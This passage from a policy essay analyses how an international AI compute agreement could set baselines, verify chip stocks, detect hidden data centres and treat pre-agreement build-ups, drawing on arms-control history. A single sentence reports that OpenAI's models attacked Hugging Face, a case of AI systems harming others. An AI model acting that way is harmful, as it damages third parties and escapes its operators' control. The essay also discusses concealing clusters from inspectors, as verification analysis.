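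Honest governments make mistakes too, so correcting a declaration is not suspicious in itself. But Syria's explanations often didn't fit what inspectors found. In late 2020, inspectors sampled several large containers and detected a chemical warfare agent that Syria had never declared making (Global Issues' *Nearly 8 years on, 'gaps, inconsistencies, discrepancies' remain over Syria chemical weapons* (2021)).

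Syria's new government gave inspectors documents and access to sites and former weapons experts. Syria had declared 26 locations, but more than 100 others may have been involved in its chemical weapons programme, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at some of them. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported that some of the rockets were of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. In August the inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

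Even with this help, 19 of the 26 problems the OPCW had identified were still unresolved in May, and 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo. By October Syria had handed over about 100,000 documents, as Jeles reported in *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (2026), and working through them will take time.

### Chips without a known owner

For AI chips, the closest thing to South Africa's plant records is the manufacturers' sales records. Auditors could compare the number sold to each country with the number its government declares.

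Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. These are probably H100-equivalents, since the total agrees with Epoch AI's estimate in that unit. Public information links 15.7 million (78 per cent) to the company that owns them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million can be attributed to China as a whole and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million untraced.

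They treat this million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A cluster that size would be nearly as powerful as Colossus 2. Any real hidden cluster would presumably be much smaller, because most untraced chips are probably in the server rooms of ordinary companies, where nobody has asked about them.

The chips' locations are harder to establish. Epoch AI has identified facilities holding about 3 million chips, only 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Sales records name the first buyer, who may have resold the chips or sent them abroad. Estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China vary widely, which shows how hard it can be to track chips after the first sale. Each government would also have to trust records kept by the other's companies. American auditors, for example, would need China's permission to see Huawei's accounts.

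An early cut-off date makes the records more important, because inspectors can't go back and count the chips that were in a building last year. They would have to count today's chips and subtract everything delivered since the cut-off date. At recent growth rates, most of the chips they found a year after that date would be too new to belong to the starting stock. If inspectors could tell from serial numbers when each chip was made, they could exclude those made after the cut-off date. An older chip might still have changed hands since then.

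### Finding hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They conclude that as the amount of compute that matters shrinks, finding hidden chips would become unmanageable before the other two tasks.

They reason that the size of a dangerous cluster matters little for the other two tasks. Inspectors in a monitored data centre can watch each chip and switch off the building if they have doubts. New chips come from a handful of factories, no matter how many a violation would take. But a smaller hidden site is harder to tell from other buildings, and more buildings could contain one, so inspectors have more to search.

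The next table uses their figures for power, cooling and the number of data centres. The last column shows how long a site would take to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the size at which the MIRI draft bans new training runs. It assumes that each H100 runs at 40 per cent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

| H100s | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres this large or larger | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 | 3 days |
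| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or supermarket | between 1,325 and 30,000 | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a shipping container | 10,000 to 30,000 | 9 to 10 months |

Satellite detection becomes less reliable for data centres below about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. A site of that size fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and a building that small would rarely need cooling towers for any other purpose. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, whose program recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. But a site just too small for Clymer's program to detect could break the draft's limit in about three days, and the draft's controls are meant to cover clusters as small as 16 H100s.

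Better training methods make the problem worse. If they become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then in four years 100 H100s could complete in under four days a training run that now takes them more than nine months.

Electricity records can help inspectors find undeclared data centres, because data centres draw a steady load day and night while most commercial buildings use less after hours. However, cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories have a similar pattern. The United States has at least 137 large cryptocurrency mines, some drawing hundreds of megawatts. Inspectors would also need the electricity company's cooperation, which a government hiding a data centre could prevent.

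Whistleblowers may know about a site that looks ordinary from outside. Large sites need construction workers, technicians and suppliers, any of whom could report the site, but a container with 100 chips might need only a few trusted people. If a government deliberately hides its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be difficult to conceal.

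In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would rely more on tracking chips than on searching for data centres, partly because a government could divide a large secret training run among many small sites. Inspectors would count the declared chips once and then use cameras to check that none left. This works well for declared chips or chips tracked from the factory, but it doesn't find chips that went missing earlier.

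### Models and past training runs

Inspectors can check some claims about a declared model. If a company submits a model for testing, inspectors need to know that it is the one the company actually uses. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model in a protected part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. That code could confirm that the tested model has the same weights as the one in use, without revealing them. Current chips may not be secure enough to withstand attacks by a determined government, and tests can miss some of a model's abilities even when the company has submitted the right one.

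Inspectors can also check a declared training run if the developer kept the data, code and checkpoints. They would start from one checkpoint, repeat a short stretch of training, and see whether the weights came out close to those in the next checkpoint. If a run had 1,000 equal stretches, repeating five chosen at random would take half a per cent of the original compute. Both sides would need a data centre they trusted not to leak the developer's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

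Inspectors would have no checkpoints to examine from an undeclared training run, so they would have to look for unexplained computing time. Suppose a company had 20,000 H100s for a year, or 175 million chip-hours. A training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 35 million chip-hours. If reliable logs accounted for 85 per cent of the company's total, the remaining 26 million would be too few for such a run. If they accounted for only 75 per cent, the remaining 44 million would be enough.

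A company's logs are weak evidence of what it did in the years before an agreement. The company wrote them, may have deleted some, and could have rented other chips that appear in someone else's records. Old electricity bills would show that a data centre was busy, but probably not what it was doing. Inspectors would have nothing comparable to the samples that exposed North Korea's inaccurate plutonium declaration, because chips don't carry evidence of their past as plutonium does.

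I don't see how anyone could prove that a list of existing models was complete. Employees are probably the best source of information about omissions, and Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes would work for checking many kinds of claim. A model that only a few researchers had used might still escape notice.

### Declaring too little or too much

Whether an owner has a reason to understate or overstate its stock depends on how the declared figure is used in the agreement. Suppose a country has 10 units of compute. It could declare 8 and hide 2, tell the truth, or declare 12. The table shows how much compute it could end up with in each case if nobody noticed.

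| Rule | Declares 8, hides 2 | Declares 10 | Declares 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy everything | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep a quarter | 4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Keep half | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Freeze | 10 | 10 | 12 |

A party gains more by hiding chips than by declaring chips it doesn't have if it must give up more than half of its declared stock, and less if it may keep more than half. This is consistent with the cases of Syria, which had to destroy everything, and the Soviet Union, which inflated its submarine count before the 1972 freeze. An equal ceiling gives no credit for a large declaration, so only parties above the ceiling are tempted to misreport, and they may hide the excess. Hiding chips under a freeze gains a country no extra units, but it might still do so to keep some chips out of inspectors' sight.

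Declaring chips that don't exist is easier to catch, because the owner has to show inspectors the chips it declared. The owner might borrow some for the day or show the same ones at two sites. Inspectors can prevent this by counting at every site at about the same time, as the IAEA did in South Africa in August 1992. They should also switch on a sample of the chips, in case the owner has included some that don't work.

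Hidden chips become a larger share of a country's total as it cuts its declared stock. A country that hides 2 of its 10 units of compute has hidden 20 per cent of the total. After it halves its declared stock, the hidden share is 33 per cent, and after a second halving it is 50 per cent. A gap in the declaration that hardly matters under a freeze could therefore ruin a later agreement to make deep cuts.

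An inflated baseline lasts longer than a hidden stock of chips. Hidden chips wear out, and if inspectors track every new chip, the owner can't easily replace them. Most will then be of little use within several years, although better training methods will make them more dangerous in the meantime. But if each party may replace its old chips, the country that declared 12 units keeps its 2 extra for as long as the agreement lasts. If it may also expand its stock by 10 per cent a year, those 2 become more than 5 after ten years.

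The parties will also make honest mistakes, so they need a way to correct their declarations. For example, during the first year an owner could add forgotten chips without penalty to the count that inspectors monitor. Those chips would also raise the owner's baseline only if it had delivery records from before the cut-off date. Owners would then have a reason to admit to chips they had left out, but not to invent any.

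## Does scaling up alone change what a party may count?

Scaling up before talks has sometimes helped to produce an agreement and sometimes delayed one. Even when it helps, it doesn't entitle the builder to a larger baseline. Governments tend to argue that building quickly will get the other side to negotiate, and then, once talks begin, to treat what they built as theirs to keep.

In arms control, a bargaining chip is a weapon or programme that a government acquires or keeps so that it can trade it away. A stock of computer chips could serve as one. If the baseline also counts the bargaining chip in its owner's favour, the other side both makes a concession to have it removed and accepts a smaller share. The United States gained in both ways in 1922, when Hughes offered to scrap fifteen unfinished battleships and used the same ships to raise the American share of tonnage. Later bargains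 were less favourable to the side that had done the building.

### Safeguard and the 1972 treaty

In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected limits on missile defence because he saw nothing wrong with a country defending itself. In March 1969 President Nixon proposed Safeguard, a system of interceptor missiles to protect American missile silos. The Senate came within one vote of denying it funding that August, and in 1970 the administration told senators that cancelling it would weaken the American negotiators. By 1971 Moscow wanted limits on missile defence so much that it asked for a treaty on that subject alone. The Americans insisted on limiting offensive missiles too, and in May 1972 they secured limits on both.

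The theory of bargaining chips predicts this sequence, but Soviet leaders had other reasons to change their minds. They had already cut back their own system around Moscow, and many scientists in both countries doubted that such defences could work. Congress might also have cancelled Safeguard if there had been no talks, so Nixon, like Hughes, may have traded away something he was about to lose.

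The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two sites each, one near the capital and one at a missile field, with up to 100 interceptors per site. The limits were the same for both, regardless of how much each had spent. The Soviet system was at Moscow and the most advanced American site was at a missile field in North Dakota, so each country could keep what it had. The United States finished the North Dakota site in October 1975, after spending about $6 billion on the programme, and the House of Representatives voted the next day to shut it down.

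### NATO's missiles in Europe

In December 1979 NATO governments decided to put 572 American missiles in western Europe from 1983, and also offered to negotiate limits on missiles of that range. They were responding to the SS-20, a Soviet missile with three warheads that could reach all of western Europe. In November 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its missiles of this type. The Soviet Union refused and proposed instead to keep as many as Britain and France had between them, which would have left the United States with none in Europe.

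The first American missiles arrived in November 1983 and the Soviet negotiators walked out. Talks resumed in March 1985, and the INF Treaty of December 1987 removed the whole class of missiles on both sides. The Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 and the United States 846.

People who favour negotiating from strength point out that Moscow accepted in 1987 roughly what it had rejected in 1981, and that the main difference was several hundred American missiles in western Europe. That is a good argument, and it is hard to see why the Soviet Union would have given up the SS-20 for nothing. But the threat to deploy achieved little in four years, during which the SS-20 force kept growing. After the deployment, the two sides went more than a year without talks while Moscow moved shorter-range missiles forward. The breakthrough also needed a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to cut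 military spending generally. In December 1988 he announced that he would withdraw troops and tanks from eastern Europe without getting anything in return.

Under the INF Treaty, neither side gained a right to keep missiles by having built them. NATO gave up all the missiles it had deployed in response to the Soviet SS-20s, in exchange for the SS-20s' removal. The alliance had accepted this in advance, because it had said from the start what it would trade its missiles for.

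### Bargaining chips that nobody traded

Weapons programmes are harder to give up than to start. In 1973 Kissinger encouraged the Pentagon to develop long-range cruise missiles, partly as something to trade in the next round of talks. By 1976 the armed forces liked the missiles too much to give them up, and the dispute over them helped prevent an agreement that year. The SALT II treaty of 1979 allowed cruise missiles on bombers and only delayed deployment of the other types. Bombers began carrying cruise missiles in 1982. The United States eventually traded away only the ground-launched version, which had become part of NATO's deployment.

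The United States also declined to trade away Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space, announced in 1983. Robert McFarlane, one of the officials who helped to start it, hoped to exchange it for cuts in Soviet missiles, but Reagan believed in it. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev offered deep cuts if the United States would confine the research to laboratories. Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without an agreement.

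Bargaining chips can also outlast the reason for building them. The United States developed MIRVs partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. It kept them after the 1972 treaty limited those defences to almost nothing, and the Soviet Union then built MIRVs too.

A data centre would be at least as hard to trade away, because it acquires customers and creditors within months. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (García Herrero, 2026) reports that the largest American cloud companies had issued more than $350 billion in bonds by late September. Lenders expect the buildings to earn money for years. A government that encourages such a build-up as leverage has to assume that the owners will resist when it tries to trade the buildings away.

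### The case for a lead

Anthropic has made the fullest case for negotiating while ahead. Its policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, recommends that the United States lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China in model capabilities by stopping chip smuggling, closing overseas data centres to Chinese companies, tightening controls on chipmaking equipment and preventing distillation of American models.

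The paper gives two reasons why a US lead would help with safety. In a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A large lead would also give Washington leverage, making the prospects for productive talks "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". Anthropic expects the lead to reinforce itself, because a company with more compute can run more experiments, find better methods and use better models to build the next ones.

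The first reason is plausible, at least for a leader that uses the spare time. The second needs evidence that a government far behind is more willing to sign, and the nuclear record suggests the opposite. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up once an international authority controlled nuclear materials everywhere. Moscow wanted the bombs destroyed first, and tested its own three years later. In 1964, when it was again behind, it turned down an American proposal to freeze launchers. The Washington conference is the better precedent for Anthropic, since Britain and Japan accepted American terms because they couldn't win a continued race. But Hughes offered Britain equality and Japan 60 per cent of American tonnage, while China has only about 11 per cent of American compute.

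Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policy. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the company was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models, as Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). The argument could still be right, but other governments will discount it.

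### Spending the lead

Amodei has changed his mind about slowing AI development. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down. In January 2026 he still thought a slowdown was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*). By September he favoured one, because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face.

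He reconciled this with his worry about China by treating the lead as something to spend. Democracies can slow down, he argued, only by the amount of their lead, a passage that Bauschard (2026) discusses in *The Race to What?*. How long that would last depends on how much they slow. If the follower keeps going at full speed and the leader goes at a fraction *s* of it, the follower catches up after

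lead ÷ (1 − *s*).

| Lead at the start | Leader at three-quarters speed | Leader at half speed | Leader stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 48 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| 24 months | 96 months | 48 months | 24 months |

Anthropic's paper put the American lead at "at least several months", so the top row is probably closest to the present. A year at half speed is worth having, since Amodei thinks even an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk. If the follower learns from the leader, it may slow down too. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends starting with American regulation and extending it to other countries later, partly because Chinese companies would then have less capable American models to draw on. If that cut China to three-quarters of full speed, a six-month American lead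 would last 24 months at half speed instead of 12.

Parrack thinks this calculation uses the wrong lead. The American advantage in models is a few months, but the advantage in compute is about 9 to 1 and would take years to close. He estimates that 3.5 times as much compute makes a laboratory's research 1.9 times as fast, which implies that speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. If so, a company that used twice as much compute for research as its Chinese rival would do research about 1.4 times as fast. It could give up some of its lead to make its models safer, rebuild the lead later, and still have most of its compute left for customers and defence.

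Parrack adds that racing may not be much faster. By October, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had set OpenAI back weeks to months. A lead in models is also of little use if China can steal the weights, so he would use some of the time to secure the laboratories.

He considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies continue to compete. If China puts all of its 10 units in one laboratory and four American companies divide 90 units equally, each company has 22.5. That is 2.25 times the Chinese laboratory's compute, which gives about 1.5 times its research speed. The advantage is smaller than the 9 to 1 ratio in total compute suggests, but it remains, and China would have no compute left for running models.

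If Parrack is right that its compute lead is what allows the United States to slow down, it will be reluctant to sign anything that shrinks that lead. It could agree to cap research, which is a limit on flow, but would want the baseline to give it full credit for its existing stock of chips. That credit would make the offer safe for Washington, but it is also the term Beijing is most likely to reject.

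### The view from second place

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual agreement.

History supports the first claim if the stress is on "permanently". Countries have accepted second place for a limited time, or in return for something they valued. Japan accepted 60 per cent in 1922 in return for a freeze on Pacific bases, but demanded equality twelve years later. The US Congress tolerated an unequal missile freeze for five years, on condition that the next agreement was equal.

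The threat is harder to assess. The most obvious way for the United States to slow Chinese AI is to restrict the supply of chips and chipmaking equipment. Threatening to do so works only if China can avoid the restrictions by agreeing, and China already faces most of them. In a September essay that called for eventual cooperation, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them. American officials have kept chip controls out of the AI talks, so they can't use the controls to bargain.

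It may also be losing value. The Trump administration decided in 2025 to license sales of Nvidia's H20, hoping to keep China dependent on American technology. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* found this hope at odds with Beijing's drive for self-reliance. By December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described a choice between trading the controls away and enforcing them properly, with something in between more likely than either. That middle course would be poor for bargaining, because China could not rely on getting chips if it cooperated and would still get some if it didn't.

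Chinese officials have so far treated the American calls for a slowdown as a way of keeping China behind. The commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei wanted both China's cooperation and a wider American lead. Two days later, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the same newspaper, quoted Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, who said that companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". It also cited Zhou Mi, of a research academy for international trade, who thought Americans assumed that others would do to them what they would do to others.

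The Global Times is a state newspaper that chooses whom it quotes, so this is evidence of what Beijing is willing to publish, not of what it would accept in private. The foreign ministry was milder. Its spokesperson Guo Jiakun complained of fearmongering but also called for all parties to develop AI jointly and openly. That leaves room for talks, though it is unclear whether they could cover limits.

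Private remarks can be as discouraging. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist recalls pointing out in Beijing how slowly the Cold War powers had come to cooperate on nuclear weapons, and being told that the arrangement had turned out badly for the Soviet side. An American can read the Cold War as proof that strength brings agreement, but Beijing may see that the weaker side signed agreements and then collapsed.

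Bauschard raises the more dangerous possibility that China might see a huge American lead as a sign that its time to act was running out. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing could move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI before the advantage became permanent. Nobody can say how likely that is, but it means that a larger lead does not always make the leader safer, even if it improves the leader's negotiating position.

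### The case for signing nothing

Some American analysts want the United States to use its lead in AI without negotiating limits. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026), Dodge and Hochberg argue that China would cheat while American courts enforced the rules at home, and that China wants limits because it is behind. They want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and to deny China chips, tools, software and cloud access for as long as it can, which they estimate at five to ten years.

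Dodge and Hochberg think a slowdown helps whoever is behind, and Ma Jihua thinks it helps whoever is ahead. They can't both be right in general, but either can be right about a particular agreement, because the effect depends on the baseline. Ma is objecting to a freeze, which favours the party with more, while Dodge and Hochberg are objecting to an equal ceiling, which favours the party with less.

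Model weights and know-how are largely impossible to inspect, but inspectors can count chips in a declared data centre. Dodge and Hochberg's article is therefore too sweeping when it claims that compute, model weights and talent are all impossible to inspect. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part that makes this claim.) The controls they want on "the chips already in the wild" would also require a government to find out where those chips are.

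R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends talks, a crisis channel and voluntary norms, but no binding limits. It cites the naval treaties and the Biological Weapons Convention as warnings. Japan left the naval treaties and built freely after the other parties had spent years designing ships to fit the rules. The Soviet Union stayed in the Convention and cheated. R Street argues that in AI, a compliant research programme would look the same as one that broke the rules, and that "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage".

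The second warning is better than the first. Secret biological weapons are a fair comparison for secret training runs or undeclared models. But Japan gave two years' notice that it would leave the naval treaty, as the treaty required, and for most of the treaty's life the United States built fewer ships than it was allowed because Congress wouldn't pay for more. The navies also had to agree on a standard for tonnage, which was about as imperfect a measure as H100-equivalents are.

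The Center for American Progress would go further than R Street in the talks. It wanted the two governments to use their September dialogue to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development, though it did not expect a treaty. García Herrero concluded after that month's summit that neither government intended to slow down.

### A ratio that one side sets

John Moolenaar has proposed allowing chip exports to China only while American compute is at least ten times China's. This is a ratio rule without an agreement, and it automatically settles the question of credit in favour of whoever writes the rule.

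Suppose the United States has 90 units and China has 10. The ratio is 9 to 1, so China may not buy any. If the United States builds up to 180 units and China stays at 10, China may buy 8. Every ten units that American companies add raise China's limit by one, and every unit China makes for itself reduces what it may buy by one. Under this rule, American scaling therefore gets full credit at any date, while Chinese scaling gets none.

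This at least makes exports predictable, but it would be a poor first offer in a negotiation. Japan thought a ratio of 60 per cent was humiliating, and this one is 10 per cent. China would also have promised nothing, so it could buy chips up to the limit and build as many of its own as it liked. If both governments wanted a ratio, they could use the same arithmetic but move the figure towards equality over time, and limit what each side built as well as what one side sold.

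### What earlier agreements credited

The following examples show what earlier agreements counted. Whether strength helped to get those agreements is a separate question.

| When or why the party built | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Before talks | CFC output in 1986 | Counted in full |
| Begun before talks, unfinished | American battleships, 1921 | Counted by share completed |
| During talks | Soviet missile silos, 1969–72 | Counted in full |
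| After signature | Soviet silos begun after 26 May 1972 | No right to finish them |
| After signature | Most developing countries' HFCs, 2020–22 | Counted in full |
| In answer to a rival | India's test of 1974, after China's of 1964 | No credit |
| In answer to a rival | NATO's missiles in Europe | No credit, and none for the SS-20 |

Parties have gained most from building during talks when the cut-off date was the day of signature. The Soviet Union had little more than a thousand land-based missiles in service when SALT I opened in November 1969 and 1,527 by October 1972. The freeze counted them all, whatever the reason for building them. Many of the silos were probably under construction when the talks began, so Moscow may not have started them to improve its position. The United States began putting MIRVs on its missiles in 1970, and the agreement didn't limit them. Both governments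 kept what they built during the two and a half years of negotiation.

The HFC case shows that credit for building after signature can be justified, because it left poorer countries room to catch up. An AI agreement could offer similar credit to countries with almost no compute, but it would make no sense to offer it to the two largest holders of compute.

These agreements used dates to decide which weapons to credit, and none credited a weapon because its owner had a good reason for building it. The Montreal Protocol's clause on unfinished factories comes closest to a test of motive, but even that clause relied on documents.

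### A test for AI

Negotiators would be wise to follow that practice, because stated motives are hard to check. Suppose a country has 90 units of compute working on the day talks on limits open, and 180 a year later. Of the 90 new units, 20 are chips it had already received but not installed when talks opened, 40 are chips its companies ordered later to serve customers, and 30 are chips they ordered after a rival announced an expansion.

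| What the agreement credits | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Chips working when talks opened | 90 |
| Also chips already delivered | 110 |
| Also later building for customers | 150 |
| Also later building in answer to a rival | 180 |

The last row of the table credits everything, even though each step down to it sounds reasonable. A company can nearly always show that a data centre has customers, and a government can nearly always point to something its rival did first. The second row is the best place to stop because its chips already existed when the talks opened, which serial numbers and delivery records can prove, so their owner can't have bought them in response to the talks.

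An owner who built for customers in good faith has a fair claim to time to adjust, and perhaps to compensation. Honoring that claim doesn't require a permanent right to more compute than the other side. Owners can also switch chips from serving customers to training, so the reason for buying them is weak evidence of the danger they pose later.

Building in response to a rival deserves more sympathy, because a government that stands still while the other side expands will be worse off if the talks fail. But if an agreement credited every response, each side would have a reason to look for something to respond to. It is better to let both sides use what they build during the talks and to credit neither side for it. That protects each side if the talks fail, without giving either a larger share if they succeed. The governments could state this in one sentence when they open negotiations, modeled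 on the "without prejudice" clauses in territorial disputes.

A party that openly builds something as a bargaining chip should get no credit for it. NATO was open in this way in 1979, when its decision to deploy new missiles in Europe also said what it wanted in return for limiting them. If the United States said it was expanding its data centres to get China to negotiate, China could reasonably ask which of them it was offering to switch off, and if the United States couldn't answer, it would be building them to keep rather than to trade.

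Restrictions on the other side's supply can raise a party's relative share of compute even if it builds nothing, so they need the same treatment. A baseline fixed on the opening day removes that gain on paper, but China would still need a way to obtain the chips that its baseline allowed.

All of this depends on a date when talks on limits open, and there isn't one yet. The dialogue between the United States and China is about risks and incidents. If the two governments had discussed the pace of development in September, as the Center for American Progress advised, that session would have been a natural date. The next meeting that takes up limits could serve instead. Until then, a government that keeps building has broken no understanding, and the other can only warn it that the new chips may not count.

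### Companies agreeing to slow down together

The same problem arises sooner between companies, because they have already said they want to slow down. Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the access that employees have, which Anthropic has committed to on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive joined the heads of the laboratories in supporting a slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented. Nvidia sells the chips, so it would lose sales under almost any limit on new compute.

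A limit on the rate of progress needs its own baseline, which is easy to overlook because a rate isn't a stock. Suppose three companies each improve their models by 10 points a year on some agreed scale, and one doubles its pace to 20 in the months before the agreement. If all three promise to halve their pace, two may improve by 5 points a year, while the third may improve by 10 because it sped up beforehand. A common limit of 5 points a year avoids this, but the company that sped up still keeps the model it trained. The companies would also need to agree that a model finished after the opening day gives its owner no extra allowance for research or further training.

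The baseline also shouldn't penalize developers for pausing. OpenAI lost weeks or months of work to pauses in 2026, so a baseline of recent progress would give it a lower limit than a competitor that had kept going. Some of those pauses followed failures in its own testing and could be called repairs rather than restraint. If the baseline comes from before the first pause, no one has to decide which pauses were restraint.

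Embedded evaluators could make such a baseline possible. From the day they arrive, they can record how much compute a company uses for research, what it is training and which models it keeps to itself. A company that lets them in early has better evidence of its starting position than one that produces its own logs a year later. This is one unilateral step that should improve a party's claim, because it documents what the party holds without increasing it.

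Companies have a weaker case than countries for keeping what they have built. A treaty needs the consent of the states it binds, so negotiators sometimes have to offer a generous baseline to get it. A national law doesn't need companies' consent, so Congress could set the same limit for all of them, or an early cut-off date, even if the largest objected. It has shown little sign of doing so. Qi reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium in September and said that AI companies could regulate themselves.

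American antitrust law is an obstacle to self-regulation because it generally forbids competitors to agree on how much each will produce. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, and Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself at all. If four companies agreed to limit new compute and let each keep its present share, they would cause the kind of harm the law is meant to prevent. They would freeze their market as well as slow their research, and a newcomer with no chips would start from zero. A regulator that approved such an agreement would have to set the baseline itself and leave room in it for companies that did not take part in the negotiations.
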